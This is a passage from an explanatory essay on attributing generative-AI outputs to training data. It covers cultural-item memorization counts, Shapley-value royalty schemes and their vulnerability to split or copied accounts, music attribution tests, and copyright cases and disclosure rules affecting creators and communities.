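For each item and culture, they searched the training data for documents that mention both. A document counts as evidence of a link if it mentions the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and the names of the culture and the item are close enough together for the model to process them at once. If the other cultures have up to twice as many mentions, the document still counts as long as the two names are within two sentences of each other. The strength of the link is then

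contribution score = documents that count as evidence ÷ all documents that mention the item

Finally, the researchers compare this score across all the cultures for which the model produced the item. If a culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they call the item "memorized" for that culture, though this does not mean that the model copied a passage. Miso soup passes this test for Japan, for example, while chicken is generic.

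By this test, the documents tied 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes to a particular culture. But the model rarely used those items in its answers:

| What the model answered with | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| A generic item, such as chicken or jeans | 79% | 91% |
| An item tied to a different culture | 11% | 4% |
| A vaguer version of a tied item, such as "robe" for "kimono" | 5% | 3% |
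| An item tied to the culture in the prompt | 4% | 1% |

The averages combine very different results for common and rare cultures. About 42% of the answers about Mexican food used items tied to Mexico, while none of the answers about food in Trinidad did. The more documents mentioned a culture, the more items the researchers could tie to it, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. They tied at least one item of clothing to only 45 of the 110 cultures.

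The model also used items from cultures with many documents when answering about other cultures, as when it put a Korean neighbour in a kimono. For food, the fewer relevant documents a culture had, the more often the model answered with another culture's dishes. An answer about a culture with few documents may therefore depend mostly on writing about other cultures, so the culture named in the prompt is not necessarily its source.

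The researchers asked 257 people born in eight of the countries whether items came from their culture or were emblematic of it. The answers agreed fairly well with the document counts, more so for clothing than for food. Where they disagreed, the counts sometimes still reflected what people use. For example, the counts tied business suits to Japan, where people wear them although they are not a Japanese tradition.

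The method has more trouble with things that cultures share. It ties the hijab to Iran, so when the model mentions a hijab for Saudi Arabia, the researchers class it as borrowed from another culture. It also ties biryani to India, so they count the dish as borrowed when the model mentions it for a Pakistani neighbour. Such results are likely because the rule for finding links requires an item to stand out for a few cultures. Suppose the model mentions a dish for 20 cultures, and the documents link it equally strongly to three of them and not at all to the other 17. Each of the three is less than 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the method assigns the dish to none of them. If only two cultures shared the dish, the method would assign it to both.

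A document about a culture may also come from someone outside it. A page that connects kimonos with Japan could be a Japanese tailor's website or an American travel blog, and both add equally to the count. The count can show what a model had the chance to learn about a culture, but not which community wrote the documents.

Li and colleagues did not test whether removing documents from the training data would change the model's answers. Their counts fit the idea that frequent pairings in the data produce the associations, but cultures that appear often in the data differ from rare ones in many other ways. One test would be to retrain the model without the documents that link kimonos to Japan and see whether it still puts the Korean neighbour in a kimono.

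## How could credit be divided among people who share a tradition?

Even if retraining shows that a model depends on a tradition, someone still has to decide how much credit each member gets. Leave-one-out effects are a poor guide, because members can often replace one another.

Suppose the works of three owners, A, B and C, give a model an ability worth 1 in total. A and B hold interchangeable material that supplies half of the value, and C supplies the other half. Removing only A's or only B's material changes nothing, because the other's remains. The leave-one-out effects are therefore 0, 0 and 1/2, so half of the value is credited to nobody.

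The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole amount. We imagine the owners joining one at a time, credit each with the value they add on joining, and average over all possible orders:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(i and everyone before i) − v(everyone before i)]

Here v(S) is the value of a model trained on the works of the owners in S. A adds 1/2 when joining before B and nothing when joining after, so A gets the average, 1/4. B also gets 1/4. C adds 1/2 in every order, so C gets 1/2.

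Shapley's rule for dividing credit is the only one that meets all four of his conditions. Efficiency means that the payments add up to the total value. Symmetry means that owners who always add the same amount get equal pay, and the null-player condition means that an owner who never adds anything gets nothing. Linearity means that an owner's payment for the combined value of two results, such as two pictures, equals the sum of the owner's payments for the two separately.

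### Royalties for one picture

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, use the Shapley value to divide the royalties from a generated work x. They define the value of a set of copyright owners as

v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p_∅(x)]

where p_S(x) is the probability of x under a model trained on those owners' works, and p_∅(x) is its probability under a baseline model, for example one trained only on public-domain works. Because of the logarithm, independent contributions add up. If one artist's works always make a picture 10 times as probable and another's make it 100 times as probable, their Shapley values are in the ratio 1 to 2. An owner's Shapley Royalty Share is their Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values set to zero.

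In one test, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the baseline model was trained on the rest of a large art collection. The painter whose style a picture resembled got the largest share. Another test used the logos of four brands. When the researchers asked for logos of Coca-Cola or DHL, which were not among the four, the shares were nearly equal. They present this as a good result because no brand gets too much. But the shares always add up to 1, so the four brands would split the whole royalty for a logo that their work had barely influenced. A developer would first have to check whether the owners' combined contribution was large enough to justify a royalty.

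### Too many combinations

An exact calculation needs a model for every combination of owners, or 2ⁿ models for n owners. That means 16 models for four painters and over a million for 20. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) describes the approach as practical only for dividing revenue among a few major data providers, and Wang and colleagues also expect their approach to work best with a handful of owners.

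One shortcut is to test a random sample of combinations. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, also reduce the computation for each combination. They prune a finished model by deleting its smallest parameters, then briefly fine-tune the smaller model on the works of the owners in the combination. They used this method to credit 258 Post-Impressionist artists, for whom an exact calculation would need about 5 × 10⁷⁷ models. Each combination took 10.5 minutes, about a nineteenth of the time retraining would take.

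The target was the aesthetic score that a program gave to each model's better pictures, rather than the probability of a single picture. The linear datamodeling score, calculated with random halves of the artists, was 0.61 for the estimated Shapley values, 0.04 for leave-one-out effects and 0.11 for the best method that summed the scores of single paintings. This test suits the Shapley method, which estimates values by fitting a sum to the results from sampled combinations.

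Even with a good ranking, removing the top 40% of artists, about a hundred people, lowered the aesthetic score by only 1.9%, so there was little credit to divide. Apparently, either the remaining artists could supply most of what the model needed, or the underlying Stable Diffusion model had learned it before fine-tuning.

According to *Compensation Design* (2026), the startup Parallel, which is building a search engine for AI agents, already uses estimated Shapley values to pay publishers and independent creators when agents use their work. Dividing credit is presumably easier for a search engine, because it has a record of the documents it supplied.

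### Owners who split or copy their work

Once money depends on the scores, owners have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose A registers a second account and submits the same material under both names. Three interchangeable accounts now share the half that A and B used to share, so each gets 1/6. A's two accounts together get 1/3 instead of 1/4, and B's share falls from 1/4 to 1/6. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that under the Shapley value an owner never loses by copying data to a second identity, if data add less value the more data the model already has.

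A contributor can gain credit by splitting material between accounts, even without copying any of it. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which a result needs the material of both A and B, so each gets 1/2. If A divides the material between two accounts and the result needs both parts, all three accounts are essential and get 1/3 each, which gives A 2/3 in total. It follows that no rule can give every registered account its exact Shapley value and also prevent owners from gaining by using false names.

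Splitting doesn't always increase a contributor's credit. In the example with A, B and C, suppose A divides the material into two parts that can replace B's only when they are together. The two parts would then get a combined 1/6, less than A's original 1/4.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, remove the incentive for owners to split their works between accounts. They calculate a Shapley value for each work and pay each owner the sum of their works' values, so an owner's payment doesn't depend on how anyone registers their works. They tested this with logos from four brands. Under the Shapley Royalty Share, splitting Google's and Sprite's images between two accounts each gave both companies more credit than Vodafone for a Vodafone logo. Under the new rule, the split made little difference.

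The new rule gives up symmetry between owners. Suppose A has two works, either of which could replace B's only work. As owners, A and B always add the same amount, but A gets 1/3 and B gets 1/6, even if A is honest and has one account. The rule also weakens the null-player condition, since an owner whose whole collection adds nothing can still earn money if some of its works would add something by themselves. Owners can also still earn more by copying their works, because every copy counts as another work. Lee and colleagues describe preventing both copying and the use of multiple accounts at once as an open problem.

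Burnat and Davidson instead group similar examples into clusters, keep a limited number of representatives from each, and calculate Shapley values for the clusters. The four conditions then apply to clusters, so the method no longer guarantees exact Shapley fairness between registered accounts. A separate rule has to divide each cluster's payment among its accounts.

They also tested the Banzhaf value, which averages what an owner adds over all combinations of the others, giving each combination equal weight. It does not guarantee efficiency. In the example with A, B and C, it gives the same payments as Shapley before any copying. After A copies the material to a second account, A's two accounts get 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 A had before. But B also falls to 1/8, and the last 1/8 of the value goes to nobody. If we scale up the payments until they add up to 1 again, A gets 2/7 in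 total, which is more than before copying.

The table shows how much each trick changed an owner's payment in Burnat and Davidson's main experiment, with eight owners and a simple classifier. A figure above 1 means the trick increased the payment.

| Payment rule | Splitting into three accounts | Splitting and copying |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each account | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Shapley value of each cluster | 1.61 | 0.96 |
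| Banzhaf value of each account | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value, with the true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Clustering stopped the copying but didn't stop owners from splitting their examples across accounts, because one owner's examples may not resemble each other. When looser clustering merged examples from unrelated owners, the gain from splitting rose to 1.84, because an owner with several accounts could take several shares of a merged cluster's payment. This is a serious problem for traditions, whose members are independent people with similar work.

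### Treating a tradition as one owner

We could also treat A and B as a single player, the tradition. The tradition gets 1/2 and C gets 1/2, and new accounts inside the tradition can't change that. But we still have to divide the tradition's half. If we divide it equally among accounts, A can gain by opening another, and if we divide it equally among works, A can gain by submitting copies. To prevent both, we would need to know who the tradition's members are and which works are really different.

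Treating a tradition as one player can also change the total credit it receives. Wang and colleagues suggest including the AI developer as a player, because no model exists without one. Suppose a result needs the developer and any one of 100 interchangeable artists. If the artists count separately, the developer gets 100/101 of the credit and they share the remaining 1/101. If they count as one player, they get half. As in collective bargaining, artists who could each be replaced are essential as a group. If the result needed all 100 artists, grouping them would instead reduce their combined share from 100/101 to half.

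*Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (Glinsky and Sokolsky, 2024) divides the reward between the artist and the model using only prompts and pictures. For a space shuttle in Van Gogh's style, it gives the model a significant part of the reward, because Van Gogh never painted a spacecraft. Like other methods that look only at outputs, it cannot identify whose images the model learned the style from.

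### One hundred documents, of which 20 are enough

Common rules for dividing credit give different results for the earlier ghost-story motif, which a model learns if at least 20 of 100 documents contain it. Each document has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but its Shapley value is 1/100, because the documents are identical and their shares must add up to 1.

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a third measure, the degree of responsibility. A factor's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that factor. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any other voter became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For the motif, we would have to remove 80 other documents before the model's output depended on any given document, so each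 document's responsibility is 1/81.

An author can use leave-one-out to check whether withdrawing one document would stop the model from learning the motif. The Shapley value gives each document's share of a payment for the motif. The degree of responsibility measures how close a document is to being decisive. It can't serve as a share of a payment, because the 100 scores add up to about 1.23 rather than 1. If only 20 documents contained the motif, the model would need all of them, so each would have a responsibility of 1 but a Shapley value of 1/20.

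Responsibility may come closest to what people mean when they say that everyone in a tradition played a part. It is never zero for a document that could have mattered, but like the leave-one-out effect, it falls when other people add copies.

### Royalties for music

The most detailed proposals for paying by attribution are in music, partly because the industry already has a system for distributing royalties. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes an equivalent of YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted songs in videos and sends revenue to their owners. The proposed version uses influence functions to estimate how much each training piece raised the probability of a generated one.

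The method was tested on a model fine-tuned on 28,000 transcriptions of pop songs. Its summed scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.41 with the actual effects of removing random sets of pieces and retraining. For three measures of musical similarity, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.07. Similarity agreed with influence on the few most influential pieces, but paying by similarity would have missed other influential pieces. Removing pieces with high influence but low similarity made a generated song less probable than removing random pieces did.

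The payment rule had a large effect on who earned what. Deng and colleagues simulated royalties for 500 generated pieces:

| Pieces paid for each generated piece | Payment rule | Share going to the top 1% of training pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All to the highest-ranked | 59.6% |
| 500 | By rank (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) | 10.8% |
| 500 | In proportion to score | 3.2% |
| 500 | Equal | 2.6% |

If each generated piece led to only one payment, at most 500 of the 28,000 training pieces could earn anything, however many contributed. Paying a longer list includes more of a tradition, but paying every piece on it equally discards most of what the scores measure.

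Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, score whole catalogues, such as an artist's recordings. They ask when the scores are accurate enough to justify royalties instead of a fixed fee, and recommend

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

limited to between 0 and 1. Informativeness is the slope of the line that best predicts a catalogue's true effect from its measured score, and risk aversion reflects how much the creator prefers a steady income. A fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. The formula assumes that someone wants payments to follow contributions. A platform that only maximised its own profit in their model would always choose a fixed fee.

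The researchers retrained an audio generator without each of 22 artists' catalogues and compared the effects with the scores from two attribution methods. At most one artist's scores were accurate enough to make royalties better than a fixed fee. The two methods ranked catalogues about equally well, but their scores differed by a factor of about 1,000, so they would have led to very different payments. In a second test, with 100 artists and a model that writes notes instead of audio, no artist's scores were accurate enough. Better methods might change this, but they would still estimate the effect of removing one catalogue, which is small for any catalogue with close substitutes.

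Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, found another problem with paying directly by score. In four music models, some of the training clips' influence was common to all the generated pieces. Earlier work has linked such influence to outliers and clips that a model predicts badly. Their owners would receive part of nearly every royalty, whatever kind of music a user asked for. The researchers therefore divide each score into three parts:

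score = average over all outputs + extra for this group of outputs + remainder for this output

A program groups outputs that depend on similar training clips. The middle part could be a basis for crediting a style, defined by what the model does rather than by a genre label. The researchers removed the 10% of clips with the highest scores for each part and fine-tuned the models again. The results indicate that each part affects the outputs it is supposed to. But the parts are not shares of money, because the method first adjusts the scores for each output to average zero, which makes many of them negative.

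Other proposals avoid estimating influence from training. *Attribution-by-Design* (Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets users choose reference songs from a catalogue and pays the songs' owners. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) tested records of such choices with a generator called MixAudio. The outputs reflected the intended features of the recorded inputs and rarely reproduced training tracks missing from the records. The records show which songs a user chose, but not the music from which the model learned how songs work, so a tradition could shape every output without anyone choosing its songs.

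The simplest method is to pay contributors by their share of the training data. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide as companies that do this, while Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence inside the model. Paying by share is easy to check, and contributors gain nothing by opening extra accounts. But it rewards copying and ignores how hard a work is to replace. If A, B and C each supplied one work, each would get 1/3, even if only C's were irreplaceable.

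### When nobody can collect

All these rules assume that every contributor has a name and a way to receive money. Deng and colleagues write that most Spotify payments go to labels, publishers and collecting agencies, which pay artists under separate contracts. Nobody would collect for an unidentified folk singer on an old field recording, or for a forum writer who left only a username.

Leaving such people out also changes what everyone else gets. Suppose B is dead and B's work has entered the public domain, while A is alive and works in the same style. The Shapley Royalty Share then depends on what the calculation does with B's work:

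| Treatment of B's work | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B counts as an owner | 1/4 | 1/4, unclaimed | 1/2 |
| The baseline model learns from it | 0 | None | 1 |
| No model in the calculation learns from it | 1/2 | None | 1/2 |

The middle row follows from the public-domain baseline that Wang and colleagues suggest. A adds nothing to a model that has already learned the style from B, so C collects all the royalties. In the last row, A also gets credit for what B could have supplied, although the real model learned from both.

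Counting B as an owner keeps the tradition's half intact, but someone has to decide what to do with B's unclaimed quarter. If B just hasn't registered, the developer could hold the money until B or B's heirs claim it. If B is unknown, the money could go to a fund for the tradition, which would need people to run it and a rule about whom it supports. Giving the quarter to A would be simpler and might encourage new work in the style. But A would then earn more because B was unknown, and would have a reason not to help identify B.

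## What do these limits mean for holding developers to account?

Different complaints about AI developers need different evidence. Members of the ghost-story forum might say that a model copied one of their stories, that the developer trained on the stories without permission, or that they deserve a share of the revenue. They might also object as a community, and others might blame the forum for a model's bad behaviour.

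| Complaint | What the evidence has to establish | Can present methods establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| An output copies a work | The model learned from the work, and the output repeats protected parts of it | Often for near-verbatim copies, rarely for looser resemblance |
| The developer trained on works without permission | The works were in the training data | Yes with the developer's records, and sometimes without them for large collections |
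| Contributors deserve payment | How much each one contributed, if payment is to follow contribution | Only roughly |
| The developer took a community's material without consent | Which training data came from the community | Partly, given good records and an agreed boundary |
| Certain data caused bad behaviour | How the model would behave without that data | In small or fine-tuned models, but rarely in a finished commercial model |

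### When an output looks like a copy

To win a copyright case in the US, an owner has to show that the defendant copied the work. Geddes explains in *The New Art Forgers* that the owner also has to show that the result is "substantially similar" to the work's protected expression. Courts often infer copying from similarity and access, meaning a reasonable chance to see the work. Attribution methods could help establish copying, but they cannot settle how much similarity the law allows.

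As a training set grows, removing any one source changes a generated picture less. This effect, called attribution decay, gives developers a possible defence. Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford argue in their journal article that a developer could use it to refute a claim of access to a work, if it scraped enough data for the decay to appear. Dai told Yavuz that a company in a legal battle could remove a copyrighted image and show that the output stays the same. Dai also saw an irony for anyone who regards training as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

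This defence stretches the meaning of access, since a developer that downloaded a drawing and trained on it plainly had access to it. The removal test shows only that the model didn't need that file to produce the output. Yavuz notes that if a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* after his paintings were removed, a company could argue in court that it had not infringed his copyright. But copying from a copy can infringe too, so a fairer test would also remove reproductions and close imitations of the painting.

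Gifford wants developers to produce outputs that are provably unattributable. In MIT's announcement, Gifford argues that companies need to revise their models this way before they can claim their outputs are not infringing derivatives, and presents this as an obligation rather than a loophole. A developer would generate many pictures, measure each one's counterfactual radius, and keep those below some threshold. Paul Melcher, who wrote Kaptur's commentary, objects that this treats a model nobody can trace as "a compliance achievement."

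Such a filter would catch pictures that depend heavily on one artist, but it could miss copies of the most widely copied works. If a famous cartoon appears on 100 websites, a near-perfect copy of it would pass unless the developer found all 100 files and counted them as one source. A picture that passes could also depend on a whole school of cartoonists. And the developer would need a model designed for exact removal, which ordinary commercial generators are not.

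James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, instead concludes from the study that technologists and courts will need other ways to assess copying. If attribution worked, a court could use it to tell whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, but the study gives reason to think that attribution will fail for the models people care about.

One alternative is to test what a model will reproduce. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, argued in a Munich court that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine songs and reproduced them in response to simple prompts. The court largely sided with GEMA in November 2025. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court treated the memorized lyrics as a reproduction that remained in the trained model. It therefore refused to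 apply the exception in German and EU law that permits copying for text and data mining.

A long verbatim match between ChatGPT's output and the lyrics makes coincidence implausible, however many copies were in the training data, so nobody needed to identify the file the model had learned them from. Verbatim matches can provide this evidence for a song or a poem, but not for a style, because a style has no fixed wording.

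The Munich ruling was not final as of July 2026, when the case was pending at the city's Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the first court pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was due to clarify the same questions. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts the Munich judgment with a British one from a few days earlier. In that case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court held that an image model that does not store its training pictures is not itself an infringing copy.

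### Training without permission

Yavuz points out that the company that made a model may still be liable for how it trained the model, even if nobody can trace a picture to its sources. The question is then whether the works were in the training data, not how much they influenced an output. A list of the training files answers that question better than any influence score. Without the list, dataset inference can sometimes detect that a large collection was used, but outsiders have trouble measuring how often such tests give false positives.

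The first US appeals court to rule on AI training reached its decision without needing to trace any outputs. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using questions based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

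ROSS's product showed users only passages from public court opinions, so comparing its outputs with Westlaw's headnotes would have revealed no copying. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court looked at what the training was for. Both products helped people find relevant law, so the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best." ROSS argued that it had taken only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court answered that each headnote is a complete work, and that ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions.

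The ruling suggests that a work's small share of the training data may be a poor defence to a claim about training, but the ruling may not apply to chatbots. ROSS's system did not write anything, and the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Lawyers still expect others to test the court's reasoning soon in generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

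In June 2025, two federal judges in California found fair use in cases about language models but disagreed about pirated books. *Training on Trial* (2026) recounts that Judge William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, held that using pirated works was infringing, while Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, did not treat the unlawful source as decisive. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion and that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The money compensates authors for how Anthropic obtained their books, and nobody had to estimate what any book contributed to the company's models.

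The largest dispute, which is still open, combines suits by newspapers, other publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in New York. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups: 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither side.

### Style and the market for similar works

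Copyright does not protect a style or the stock elements of a genre, such as a superhero's cape and secret identity. Geddes defends leaving styles unprotected, because an artist with a monopoly on a style could stop others from developing it. Some artists have won trademark protection for their style as the distinctive look of a product, but many have failed. So tracing a picture's style to the New Yorker's cartoonists would not establish infringement, even if the attribution method were perfect.

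Brendan Loper's clearest complaint, about the false signature, may not require an attribution method. US trademark law can cover false statements of origin that are likely to confuse consumers, although Geddes notes that the law applies only to commercial uses and favours creators whose names people recognise.

Market dilution is a newer argument that concerns imitation on a huge scale. US courts weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair, including its effect on the market for the original. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office suggested that this effect could include competition from works in the same style. It reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model learned from.

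Judge Chhabria took up the argument in *Kadrey* a month later. He accepted that Meta's model would not reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. He wrote that a single competing novel would do little harm, but that a model can generate millions. He still ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had not developed the argument or gathered evidence for it. Judge Alsup had rejected the same argument two days earlier in *Bartz*, comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write.

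At least 44 of the 56 briefs in the OpenAI case discuss dilution, according to Kang. The Association of American Publishers warns that large numbers of generated books will reduce publishers' sales and visibility. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replies that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep competing romances off the market if they don't infringe. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) makes the same argument in its subtitle, "Competition Is Not Infringement."

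Geddes adds that the theory could extend beyond AI. If a work can infringe by competing with another, without repeating its protected expression, human authors who write in a popular genre could face claims too. Chhabria's reasoning offers them some protection because it depends on the unprecedented volume of AI output, but later courts would have to decide how much volume is enough.

Dilution comes closest of the copyright arguments to fitting a tradition, because it concerns works of the same kind, whoever made them. Nobody has to trace a generated romance to a particular novel. But the copying still has to cause the harm, and whether it seems to depends on which books are left out of training for comparison. A model trained without one novelist's books would probably write just as many romances, so those books would seem to have caused no harm. If all copyrighted romances were left out,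 the model might write far fewer or far worse ones.

US law partly supports the wider comparison. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court told judges to also consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. But a model that had learned the genre from out-of-copyright novels might also flood the market. Retraining could test this in principle, and the plaintiffs would also need sales evidence. Melcher advises image owners to collect licensing data and rate histories rather than pictures that resemble their own.

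### Paying without tracing each output

A developer can pay for training data without knowing which works influenced which outputs. Under a blanket licence, it pays one fee for a whole catalogue. Wührl and colleagues point out that such licences can meet some of the financial needs of creators without fine-grained attribution. The licences do less for a creator's reputation, because people can recognise someone as an expert only if they know what that person contributed.

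The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief in the OpenAI case that a robust market for training licences already exists. Some deals also include credit. The *Financial Times*, for instance, lets ChatGPT summarise its articles with links back to the newspaper. Geddes cautions that many creators lack the bargaining power to make such deals, and that many AI firms cannot afford them.

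Music companies are trying to connect payment more closely to outputs. Universal Music Group has partnered with the startup ProRata.ai on a system meant to pay artists in proportion to their contribution to each output. In September 2025, the Swedish collecting society STIM launched a collective licence for AI music companies that uses attribution technology from the startup Sureel. In its case against the music generator Suno, GEMA said it wanted fees for training, generating songs and what users do with the songs afterwards.

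The royalty tests described earlier do not support precise payments based on influence. Morreale and colleagues call attribution to training data "epistemologically and technically intractable" and would instead pay for the reference songs users choose. Their design may not avoid the problem entirely, because if a user picks a song for its guitar sound and says nothing about rhythm, the model may take the rhythm from its training. The researchers suggest that the system could select another reference song to fill the gap.

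A pooled scheme separates how much developers pay from how the money is divided. If a law required developers to pay 3% of their revenue into a fund, a company with $1 billion in revenue would owe $30 million, whether or not anyone could trace a single picture to its sources. The fund could divide the money by catalogue size, sales or some measure of use. It could also reserve a part for traditions whose contributors nobody can identify.

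Such a fund would not depend on anyone's leave-one-out effect, so artists would not lose payment because others could replace them. Someone would still have to choose a rule for dividing the money, and every rule favours some contributors. A compulsory scheme would also take away an owner's right to refuse, and artists who object to the training itself might see payment as a poor exchange for that right.

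### A legal right to credit

Many artists want recognition as well as money. Geddes proposes that the US Congress require AI developers to disclose copyrighted training data in the metadata (descriptive information) attached to their models' outputs. This would help people find the originators of a popular style without stopping anyone from imitating it. Geddes prefers this to the dilution theory, which could restrict new work.

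The proposal works best for a model trained on one artist's work. After the Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died, a user known as 5you trained an image model only on his drawings. A label could truthfully state that the model had learned from Kim's work and that he had not endorsed the result.

A model trained on billions of works is much harder to label. Credits for open-source software can already run to tens of thousands of pages, because many of its licences require credit for every contributor. Geddes considers requiring credit only above a threshold, such as half of the training data. But a chatbot's answer can rest entirely on one scholar's theory even if that scholar wrote a tiny fraction of the data. In one conversation, Anthropic's model Claude explained the theory of contextual integrity to Geddes without naming Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it.

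Geddes therefore thinks it is better to attribute each output, but acknowledges that this is technically difficult. For a scholar's named theory, searching for the source may be enough. For a drawing in a common style, attribution decay suggests that there may be no individual artist to name. Listing the training data avoids this problem, but the same long list would then accompany every picture, whether a cartoon or a watercolour. People can also easily strip the metadata from a file.

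A broader duty to credit every influence would be hard to apply because each source has sources of its own. The US Supreme Court described this problem in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), using the example of the film *Carmen Jones*. The film came from a musical by Oscar Hammerstein II, which was based on an opera by Georges Bizet, which drew on a novel by Prosper Mérimée. The court declined to require a "search for the source of the Nile and all its tributaries." Geddes agrees, and would leave human artists free to borrow without a legal duty of credit.

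The difficulty is worse for traditions because people disagree about where they came from. Geddes, for example, asks how much country music owes to African American artists. A court could hardly order a developer to state the correct answer, and US free-speech law limits what the government can compel anyone to say. Credit also cannot prevent every harm. When ChatGPT users flooded the internet with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli in 2025, most people already knew where the style came from, so labels would not have made it feel less commonplace.

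### What disclosure would need to include

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. One purpose is to help copyright owners check whether developers respected their requests to opt out of text and data mining. In the US, a bill introduced in 2024 would require developers to give the Register of Copyrights a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data.

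A small community may learn very little from a summary that satisfies a large publisher. In its template, published in July 2025, the European Commission asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A big forum with its own website might appear on that list, but a small one probably would not, and neither would stories that its members had posted on a larger platform or copies that other people had made. Geddes notes that compiling and checking even the title, author and date of billions of scraped works would take enormous resources.

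A more useful record for communities would let people search for a web address or passage and see where it appeared in the training data. Someone would still have to decide which results belong to the tradition.

Melcher argues that developers have to create the records before training, with signed lists of what they licensed or took and credentials attached to the files. He believes no forensic tool could recover this information from a finished model. That is too strong as a general claim, since models sometimes reproduce their training text. But it is a sensible rule for diffuse sources, where the model alone is unlikely to reveal who contributed.

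An auditor can use a list of files to establish what a model was trained on, but not how much any group of files affected its outputs. To measure that, the auditor would also need the data and the training procedure, so that they could retrain at least a smaller model without that group. Developers could give auditors this access without publishing private or copyrighted material.

### When a community objects

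A community may object that a developer used its songs or stories without asking permission, even if they had no measurable effect on the model. A leave-one-group-out effect of zero does not answer that objection, just as the size of ROSS's borrowing did not excuse it.

Copyright law is a poor fit for many such claims. It usually protects works by identifiable authors for a limited time, while a traditional song or pattern may be centuries old and have no known author. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are based on collective interests instead. Under them, Indigenous peoples should have authority over data about their communities and knowledge, and should benefit from its use.

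Applying such principles to AI training requires decisions that people cannot settle with attribution methods. A museum might legally own a recording it made of a ceremony, although the community never agreed to its publication. Members of the community may also disagree about who can give permission, and only the community can decide who speaks for it. Records of where a recording came from could help members find it in a dataset and negotiate over it.

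The Ghibli episode shows how credit can go only to the most famous name. Geddes cites the legal scholar Primavera de Filippi, who describes Hayao Miyazaki's films for the studio as deeply rooted in Shinto animism and Japanese folklore. A label naming Studio Ghibli would be accurate but would omit this older tradition, and naming Japanese folklore would include the tradition without giving anyone in particular a say.

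Communities may do better by acting as a group. Wührl and colleagues cite proposals for coalitions of data creators that bargain collectively with AI companies. Group-removal experiments could help a coalition estimate its bargaining power, if the developer allowed them. A coalition could also negotiate conditions unrelated to influence, such as keeping sacred material out of the training data.

### When someone blames the data for bad behaviour

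A regulator can document a chatbot's dangerous advice without knowing where the model learned it. The developer chose the training data, trained the model and released it, so regulators need not wait for an attribution study to hold the developer responsible. Attribution matters more for fixing the problem, since removing the wrong data would not change the behaviour.

Attribution also matters when a developer blames a model's outputs on the people who wrote its training data. Influence scores can fail to distinguish harmless text from unsafe text in a similar style, so a list of high-scoring posts is weak evidence against the people who wrote them. A developer that blames a forum should have to support the claim with a controlled retraining test, like the one proposed earlier for stories about dangerous AI.
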